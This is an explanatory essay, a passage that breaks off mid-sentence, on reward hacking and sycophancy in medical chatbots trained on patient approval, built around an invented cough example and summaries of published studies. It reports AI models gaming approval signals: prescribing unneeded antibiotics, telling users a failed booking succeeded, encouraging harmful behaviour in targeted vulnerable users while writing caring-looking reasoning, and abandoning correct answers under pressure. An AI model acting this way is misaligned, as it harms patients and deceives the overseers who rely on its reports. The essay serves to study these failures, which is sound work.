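A correlation between a signal and health describes care that patients have already received, but training changes that care. A system that learns to raise the signal gives some replies more often and others hardly ever, so the correlation may not hold for the new mix of replies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control.

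### Four replies to a cough

The following example and its numbers are invented. A telehealth assistant can give four replies to people with a viral cough. Approval is the average patient rating out of 100. The health effect is in arbitrary units, where 0 means the reply makes no difference.

| Reply | Approval | Health effect | Share of past replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed dismissal | 50 | −2 | 30% |
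| Explanation | 75 | 0 | 30% |
| Explanation with a symptom plan | 85 | +1 | 30% |
| Unneeded antibiotic | 91 | −1 | 10% |

In past use, approval averages 72.1 and health averages −0.4. Their covariance is 15.24 and their standard deviations are 15.3 and 1.2, so their correlation is 15.24 / (15.3 × 1.2), or about 0.83. Many teams would accept a signal with that correlation. The correlation is high because 90% of past replies were of the first three kinds, and among those, more attention both pleases patients and helps them. The antibiotic pleases patients for a different reason, but it was too rare to lower the correlation much.

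A policy that maximises only approval gives everyone the antibiotic. Approval rises to 91, but health falls to −1, below its level before training.

### Light and heavy optimisation

Training rarely goes that far, because RLHF usually penalises drift from the starting model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With this penalty, the best policy has an exact form:

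new share ∝ past share × exp(approval / *b*).

Here *b* is the strength of the penalty, and the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. A large *b* keeps the assistant close to its past behaviour, and as *b* shrinks, approval increasingly determines what the assistant does. The antibiotic's six-point lead over the symptom plan multiplies its odds relative to that plan by 1.8 when *b* is 10, and by 20 when *b* is 2.

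| Penalty strength *b* | Symptom plan | Antibiotic | Mean approval | Mean health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 30% | 10% | 72.1 | −0.40 |
| 20 | 45% | 20% | 80.8 | +0.09 |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 84.5 | +0.17 |
| 5 | 45% | 49% | 87.3 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 29% | 70% | 89.1 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 13% | 87% | 90.2 | −0.74 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 91.0 | −1.00 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly removes rushed dismissals, which had the lowest approval and the worst effect on health. At *b* = 10 they make up less than 2% of replies. After that, further gains in approval come mainly from replacing symptom plans with antibiotics. Health peaks near *b* = 11 and drops below its starting level around *b* = 3. Approval rises throughout, so a team that tracked only approval would see steady improvement.

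The positive correlation between approval and health also disappears. Among the replies that the assistant gives, it is about −0.1 at *b* = 10 and −0.98 at *b* = 2.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same rise and fall in a real language model. They trained a small general-purpose chatbot on scores from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and treated the scores of a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the truth. The chatbot's true score was 16.37 before training. After training, it was 16.25 with a heavy KL penalty, 16.81 with a moderate one and 8.80 with the lightest. Even at the best setting for this penalty, one of five training runs went badly wrong, and another language model preferred that run's answers to the starting model's only 12% of the time. The questions were not medical and the "true" scores came from a model, so the experiment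 is evidence for the shape of the curve but not for where a clinical system would peak.

A more capable system can have the same effect as a weaker penalty. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and epidemic response, and used them to train models of very different sizes. For five of the nine rewards, larger models scored worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the reward was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small models learned to merge a car onto the highway. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving fast. This kept the average speed high but prevented the stopped car from finishing its commute.

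Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of these tasks and often remained so after training. A hospital that kept the same approval target but upgraded to a stronger model could therefore go from helping patients to harming them. Because some of the drops were abrupt, a good trend across earlier versions would be only weak evidence that the next one is safe.

### How a measure comes apart from its goal

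David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and each could affect approval.

- *Luck.* If a team tests hundreds of replies and keeps the one with the best average rating, its raters were probably a little generous. The reply may still be good, but it will be less good than its rating suggests.
- *Extremes.* A relationship that holds for ordinary replies can fail for the unusual ones that score highest, which is what happens in the cough example.
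- *Causes.* Patients at a well-staffed clinic may get longer consultations and also recover faster. A chatbot that writes longer messages copies the length without the staffing.
- *Gaming.* People who benefit from a high score can manipulate it, as a clinic does when it invites only its happiest patients to leave a rating.

Collecting more ratings per reply reduces luck but not the other three, because even a perfectly measured average rating would still be an average of the wrong thing.

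### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let *J*₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

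This means a team could switch from π to π′ and improve the proxy while making the true result worse. Approval and health are hackable in the cough example because switching from the symptom plan to the antibiotic raises approval from 85 to 91 but lowers health from +1 to −1.

Skalse and colleagues then found that almost no proxies are safe under this definition if a policy may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. A safe proxy must either be constant, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

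The first three cough replies show why the condition is so demanding. They rank in the same order on approval and health, but policies that mix them may not. Giving the symptom plan to 70% of patients and the rushed dismissal to the other 30% averages 74.5 for approval and +0.1 for health, while giving everyone the plain explanation scores 75 and 0. The plain explanation therefore scores higher on approval even though the mixture is better for health. To rule out every reversal of this kind, differences in approval would have to be proportional to differences in health, which means approval would measure health on a different scale.

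Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because the same result holds for them. A finite list of policies is an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list of policies that behave differently has at least one useful safe proxy, but it may not be the one a team has chosen. If the assistant must give every patient the same one of the first three replies, approval and health never conflict, but adding the antibiotic to the list makes approval unsafe again.

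The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. The mixture above improves health by only 0.1 units over the plain explanation, and no sensible clinic would dismiss 30% of its patients for that gain. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

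### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how developers choose proxies. They start from a *base policy*, such as current practice. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

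By this definition, approval in the cough example is a 0.83-correlated proxy. The assistant is reward hacking at *b* = 2 but not at *b* = 10, where its health score is above the −0.4 of current practice. Improving on current practice can be a weak test, though. At *b* = 5 the assistant passes this test with a health score of −0.05, even though a gentler version of the same training would have reached +0.17.

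The main benefit of the definition is a guarantee. Write *g* for the gain in approval over past use, in standard deviations. Write χ² for the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. For single replies,

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (past share) − 1.

The change in health, also in standard deviations, is then at least

(1/*r*) × [*g* − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)].

Under this formula, favouring a rare reply raises χ² more than favouring a common one, because the past share is in the denominator. Giving everyone the antibiotic, which had a past share of 10%, makes χ² equal to 1/0.1 − 1 = 9.

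Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, built on this definition. They considered every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy, assumed the worst of them and trained the system to do as well as possible in that case. Their calculation gives a tighter guarantee, in the same units:

*r* *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

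The next table applies both formulas to the cough example and converts the results to units of health.

| Policy | Least change in health, Laidlaw and colleagues | Least change in health, Liu and colleagues | Actual change in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 10 | +0.42 | +0.50 | +0.57 |
| *b* = 2 | −0.37 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Always the antibiotic | −0.64 | −0.61 | −0.60 |

A team that knew the approval scores, the past shares and the correlation could therefore have shown in advance that *b* = 10 would improve health, without knowing the effect of any individual reply. It would also have had reason to doubt that *b* = 2 would improve health.

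Estimating *r* requires measuring health in a sample of past cases, and if the estimate is too high, the guarantee is false. Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose *r* when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. Across their simulated tasks, their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

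Neither guarantee covers a reply that never occurred in past use. The correlation places no limit on how low the true reward for such a reply could be. This gap is more serious for a chatbot than for a system that chooses among 25 doses, because language models can write replies that no clinician has ever given.

### Cheaper insulin

A simulated medical task shows how far a plausible proxy can fail. In an FDA-approved simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the system reads a patient's glucose level and chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the true reward is a standard measure of risk to the patient's health, and the proxy is cost. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes that cost as the money spent on insulin and hospital visits. Cost is a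 plausible proxy because an insurer might reasonably hope that a patient who stays out of hospital is well.

The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller. The figures below are median scores (in thousands) on the true health measure over five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
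| Trained on cost, with the best KL penalty on changes in dosing | −73.4 |
| Trained on cost, with the best penalty on changes in patients' states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the health measure itself | −43.4 |

Cost and health were correlated under the base policy, yet training on cost alone made the health score more than eight times worse. The system saved money by giving less insulin, and glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The hospital bills didn't prevent this, probably because they covered only episodes of low blood sugar, as in the cost formula that Pan and colleagues used with the same simulator. A patient who gets too little insulin has fewer of those episodes, so the system would save on both insulin and emergency visits, and high blood sugar would add nothing to the cost.

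The two penalties in the middle of the table performed very differently. The penalty on dosing compares the new doses with the old ones for a patient in a given state, and each new dose was only slightly smaller. But small reductions add up over thousands of decisions, and the patient ends up in states that the old controller almost never allowed. The other penalty measures this shift in the patient's states directly. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, but they can differ over a long course of treatment or repeated conversations with the same patient.

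The score of −47.6 is encouraging because it shows that even a poor proxy can improve on current practice if the system stays close to that practice. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true health score, which a team that needs a proxy may not have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead corrected the cost reward with simulated judgements of which treatment course was better. That worked well, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated when they trained on the corrected reward for longer.

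Pan and colleagues had earlier used the simulator with the roles reversed, treating the patient's costs as the true goal and health risk as the proxy. They had in mind a patient who could not afford the safest treatment. Larger models reduced the risk of low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about spending more to lower risk because they start from different goals, and more simulation would not show which goal is right.

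### What the rater cannot see

Making a treatment look good doesn't change what insulin costs, but it can win a system approval, because the person giving it has to judge from incomplete information.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem with the example of a software agent whose human rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log might mean that everything worked or that something failed out of sight. The rater has to form a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), the probability that events *s* took place given the observation *o*. If the rater scores what probably happened, the rating is

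rating = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × value(*s*).

An agent can raise this number by improving what happens, or by changing what the rater sees.

The antibiotic's high approval in the cough example could arise as follows. Suppose patients would rate an antibiotic at 95 if they knew they needed it and at 55 if they knew they did not. They can't tell a viral cough from a bacterial one, and they trust the assistant enough to put a 90% probability on needing the drug. Their average rating is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91. If they knew they did not need it, the average would be 55, and the symptom plan would score much higher. The patients are honest and reason soundly, but their ratings still favour the wrong treatment, and collecting more ratings would not correct this.

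Much of what matters in medicine is hidden from patients in this sense. A patient who receives a reassuring answer cannot tell whether the assistant ruled out pneumonia or never considered it. Some harms, such as antibiotic resistance, also fall on other people, and a patient's rating would not reflect these even if the patient knew everything about their own case. Training on approval can therefore favour replies that leave out bad news or make a show of effort, such as by asking a long list of questions that have no bearing on the advice.

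Asking for the rating two weeks later would help with some conditions, but not much with a cold. Most viral coughs clear up on their own, and a patient who took an antibiotic may well think the drug cured them.

### When the system changes the rater's mind

The patient's belief also depends partly on what the assistant says. If it speaks confidently of "a chest infection that needs treatment", patients might become certain that they need the drug, and the average rating would rise from 91 to 95 even though the medical facts and the prescription are the same. The better ratings for a bronchitis diagnosis in the telemedicine study by Kambam and colleagues are consistent with this effect.

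The change can outlast a single conversation. A patient who got better after an unnecessary antibiotic may expect one next winter, and rate a plain explanation at 60 instead of 75. The approval scores the team measured before release would then be out of date, partly because the system changed what patients expect. Retraining on fresh ratings would make this worse, since the new ratings would favour antibiotics even more. The correlation guarantees do not cover this case either, because they hold only if the proxy stays fixed while the policy changes.

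Forbidding the system to change anyone's mind would not solve the problem, because good explanations change minds too. A doctor who persuades a worried parent that a cold needs rest and fluids has changed what the parent wants, and has probably improved the rating too. The rating rises after both good and bad persuasion. To tell them apart, the team needs to know whether the patient now believes something true, which the rating does not record. The next section describes experiments that test how often training language models on user feedback leads to bad persuasion.

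### When the harm stays small

Weak optimisation is the simplest protection. In the cough example, health stays above its original level as long as *b* is more than about 3. In a real project, a team would not know that number, so it would need some measurement of health to decide when to stop.

The harm also depends on how many ways the system has to please people without helping them. An assistant that cannot prescribe antibiotics, order scans or name a diagnosis has fewer such ways, but it can still flatter and reassure.

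Harmful replies also matter less if they are rare at the start. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradients, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. They proved that a wrong reward for an output has little effect over a limited period of training if the starting policy hardly ever produces that output. The cough example behaves similarly. If antibiotics had made up 0.1% of past replies instead of 10%, with the other three replies sharing the rest equally, health at *b* = 2 would be +0.88 instead of −0.74. Stronger optimisation removes this protection. At *b* = 1 health falls to −0.10, and a policy that purely maximises approval still gives everyone the antibiotic. Similarly, in the proof by Shang and colleagues, the starting probability needed to keep the effect negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of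 training.

Errors among badly rated replies are usually harmless too. Shang and colleagues show that an output scored below the starting policy's average reward will generally not become more common. If patients had rated the rushed dismissal at 60 instead of 50, training would still have eliminated it. A low score does harm when the reply is actually the best available, such as sound advice that patients dislike, because training then eliminates that reply. These results come from a simplified model with one prompt and exact calculations, but they suggest that a team with limited money for checking health outcomes should spend it on the replies with the highest approval, especially those the starting system already gives fairly often.

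## Sycophancy in models trained on approval

When a patient wrongly believes that antibiotics will cure their cold, a chatbot can agree or correct the mistake. Whether training on patients' ratings makes a model more sycophantic depends on the rewards that agreement and correction earn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact condition under which it does.

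### When preference training increases agreement

Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let *r* be the reward for the reply. The strength of optimisation is β, which is 1/*b* in terms of the penalty *b* from the cough example. Once training reaches its optimum, the share of replies that agree has changed by

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / E[exp(β*r*)],

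where the covariance and the average cover the replies that the model gave before training. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises when the covariance is positive. In plain terms, preference training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards.

Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if replies that agree with the patient receive a higher average reward than corrections. Under heavy optimisation, a few replies with very high rewards can determine whether it rises. In an invented example, a model agrees with the patient in 20% of its replies, and every correction receives a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies receive 0, and the tenth, which is unusually warm and well written, receives 4. Agreeing replies average only 0.4, so light optimisation would reduce sycophancy, but heavy optimisation could increase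 it by favouring the few that receive 4.

| Strength of optimisation β | Replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 91% |

A team that tested a lightly trained version would see sycophancy fall slightly, and might therefore train harder. As in the cough example, the change also depends on the starting model. It is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the starting model's replies that agreed.

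For each pair of answers with one agreeing and one correcting, we can calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward model capable of matching the raters' choices gives agreement the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds across all pairs is positive. A majority for agreement is not enough, because firm rejection of a few dangerous answers can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. If 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten and 99% prefer correction in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward.

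Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, based on the second reason, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They did not test this, but it would apply to patients who rate their own chats.

Researchers measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to general-knowledge questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the scores favoured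 agreement and reduced it where they favoured correction. Preference training can therefore make a model less sycophantic on many questions. Overall, though, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

Shapira and colleagues propose replacing the reward *r* with *r* − λ*A* on prompts that contain a false belief, with the penalty λ just large enough to return agreement to its starting level. In the example above, with β = 2, a penalty of 1.85 would lower agreement from 91% to 20%. They proved that, of all policies that do not increase sycophancy, the resulting policy stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

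The penalty does not change the original 20%. It also depends on software that can detect a false belief and whether a reply endorses it, and training may favour replies that endorse the belief in ways the software fails to detect. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. In medicine, a developer could build the software from questions with known answers, but many of patients' beliefs about their own illness cannot be checked against a known answer.

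### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that became an unplanned test of user ratings as a reward. The company already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

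The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI, which changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update.

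The trial with real users was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were partly the same kind of signal used in the reward.

The episode is limited as evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report results for a version with every change except the thumbs data, which would have isolated the effect of the ratings. The account still suggests how a hospital could go wrong while keeping accuracy in the reward, because adding star ratings lowers the relative weight of everything else.

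### Ratings from simulated users

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of ratings, though with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by a second language model, which also gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback and used the updated version in the next round.

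In the therapy conversations, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good feedback to replies that supported it. The original model almost always responded responsibly. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, and sometimes advising users on how to do it. In another task, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

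Few real patients would approve of a therapist encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful replies. Even when this group made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Harmful replies to the 2% did not lower ratings from the other 98%, so treating the two groups differently earned the most reward. The model still targeted these users when the notes did not say that they were gullible.

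Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Having a trained model write out its reasoning before replying also did little to reveal the problem. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a clinical reviewer who read only the reasoning could easily have found it caring.

The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful replies in therapy but improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which GPT-4o-mini missed and which would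 be harder for anyone to notice.

The experiment used small models and very short conversations, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. They found similar effects in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that ratings alone can teach a safety-trained model to do harm, if some users reward the harm and the model can tell who they are. Williams and colleagues did not estimate how many real patients would reward harm. Real users' ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in the later GPT-4o update, which supports part of the finding outside the laboratory, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out particular users.

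Williams and colleagues also explain why outside raters are somewhat safer than users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A patient's messages, however, reveal their fears, beliefs and habits, and the same patient then rates the reply.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Later work has revised the common assumption that sycophancy mostly starts with preference training, which follows pretraining on ordinary text and supervised training on example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions.

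Three tests measure sycophancy. The factual test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user's stated views, where 50% is neutral. The social test averages several measures of undue validation in personal advice. Higher figures mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised training | After preference training |
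|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

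Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Most of the rise in social sycophancy came from supervised training. The largest late increase on any test came after OLMo 3 was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that used no human approval. Its sycophancy on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

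The preference data still favoured sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and in all three models the preferred answers showed more of that pattern than the rejected ones. The supervised stage probably mattered more because it had 7 to 43 times as many examples.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about ratings from patients. The models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which may encourage models to please users less strongly than a user's thumbs-up on their own conversation does. Much of the supervised data also came from larger commercial models already trained on preferences, so human approval may have shaped the examples the small models copied.

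*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours that emerge at different stages of training. When a wrong suggestion came in the same message as the question, it influenced models even straight after pretraining, and it influenced them more if it came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. When a user instead replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," models that had only been pretrained mostly kept their answer. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from.

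That second behaviour was already present after supervised training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but it increased at every stage in OLMo 2.

Training on approval is one of several causes of sycophancy, and its effect depends on what the raters reward. A clinical team that avoids patient ratings can still get a sycophantic model, because the general-purpose model it starts from may already be sycophantic. Fine-tuning on transcripts in which an assistant is always agreeable would probably make the problem worse.

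### Training for warmth

People like a friendly manner, so training on approval may also make models less accurate by making them warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the effect of warmth without using ratings. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then used supervised training to teach that style to five models, including GPT-4o. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

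The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four sets of test questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points overall and 8.6 points on medical exam questions. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. It grew from 6.8 points on plain questions to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Patients in a clinic are often frightened or unhappy, and many arrive with a theory about what is wrong.

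The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models respond that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and speculate about how it could help.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

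This experiment shows that training a model to have a trait patients might reward can reduce its accuracy, even when the training examples keep the factual content unchanged. It does not show that approval training causes errors, because the training did not use anyone's approval. The result also complicates the recommendation to use satisfaction ratings only to choose between ways of explaining the same medical advice. A team that trains a model on the highest-rated style should check afterwards that the advice has not changed.

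### Medical tests of finished models

Most medical studies of sycophancy test models that are already on the market. They measure how often a model gives in, but they can't show which part of its training was responsible, because they don't compare a version trained on approval with one that wasn't.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, gave five language models requests that made no medical sense. For example, they asked the models to tell people to avoid a brand-name drug and take the generic version instead, although the two were the same medicine. Some models complied every time, even though they could match the brand and generic names when asked. Refusals became more common when the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. Training on examples of such requests also increased refusals.

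*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) added a wrong suggestion to medical exam questions with known answers, either as the user's plain opinion or as the opinion of a self-described medical expert. The figures show how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Plain opinion | Claimed expert |
|---|---|---|
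| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 |

Christophe and colleagues also calculated a sycophancy score, which counts switches from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one and subtracts an estimate of random switching. They write that GPT-5.2 scored 0.05 or lower even under expert pressure, but their results list 0.17. The higher figure fits the 11-point fall in accuracy much better, so GPT-5.2 was probably more easily swayed than the older GPT-4o.

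They report that models trained to reason at length were especially vulnerable to wrong suggestions from claimed experts, and often used their reasoning to justify them. The evidence for this is hard to assess because the detailed results for the main pairs of Qwen models give identical figures for plain opinions and expert ones, which looks like a copying error. Wrong suggestions had a much smaller effect when the researchers moved the claim of expertise from the user's message to the model's standing instructions, and this separate result is easier to use. A hospital could use those instructions to tell the model that its users are doctors, but it would have to test the full set-up, since it cannot stop doctors from mentioning their job in a question.

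*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put models under more pressure than an exam question with a single suggestion does. It simulated emergency visits in which a patient keeps asking for something they don't need: an opioid for ordinary back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. One language model played the patient for ten exchanges and used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a supposed journal article. The model being tested played the doctor. The researchers gave it the relevant guideline and told it to follow the guideline and be empathetic.

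Across 1,425 visits with 19 models, the doctor gave in during 0% to 100% of visits, depending on the model. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Opioid | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 32% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
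| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini resisted in all 75 of their visits, though with that many visits the true rate of giving in could still be as high as 4.9%. The patient's tactic made no detectable difference, but the choice of model made a large one. GPT-5 would have had a perfect score if the test had covered only opioids and antibiotics, which shows the risk of relying on one type of request. Peng and colleagues suggest that the harm from an unnecessary scan is less vivid than the harm from an opioid, so a model may give it less weight.

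Three language models judged whether the doctor had given in, and their majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with two physicians who reviewed 95 of the conversations. The study did not measure how well the doctors communicated, so it is unclear whether the models that did not give in would also have satisfied a patient, as the clinicians with antibiotic training at the telemedicine company did.

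In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 consumer health questions, varying the circumstances instead of the request. When the user included a false claim with the question, models endorsed it in 2.5% of trials. When the user challenged a correct answer with the false claim, models endorsed it in 7.0% of trials.

After a correct answer, models also gave in more often to self-described physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%). Endorsement rose from 2.0% to 3.1% when the user cited several invented sources along with the question, but fell from 8.7% to 5.7% when the user cited them to challenge an earlier answer. Two of the models spent more of their written reasoning assessing the user's evidence when they had already dealt with the medical question, which may explain the difference. Ping and colleagues acknowledge that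 such reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer.

Giving the model the correct answer in its instructions lowered the rate under challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%. Developers of medical chatbots often connect them to a trusted reference to supply the facts, but a model can have the right facts and still abandon them when someone objects.

These rates are far below those in the simulated emergency visits, where the models gave in more than a third of the time overall. The simulated patients pressed for a specific treatment over ten exchanges, while Ping and colleagues' users objected once to a factual answer. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a chatbot would give in to real patients. Here too, the results depend on which questions are asked. Models endorsed false claims in 16.6% of trials about risk factors and how common a disease is, compared with 1.8% to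 5.5% for other topics.

### How much of the yielding is uncertainty

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should reconsider when a patient objects, and the same could be true of a model. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that many studies mistake such doubt for a wish to please. To separate the two, they asked each model the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times and measured how much its answers varied, using the entropy

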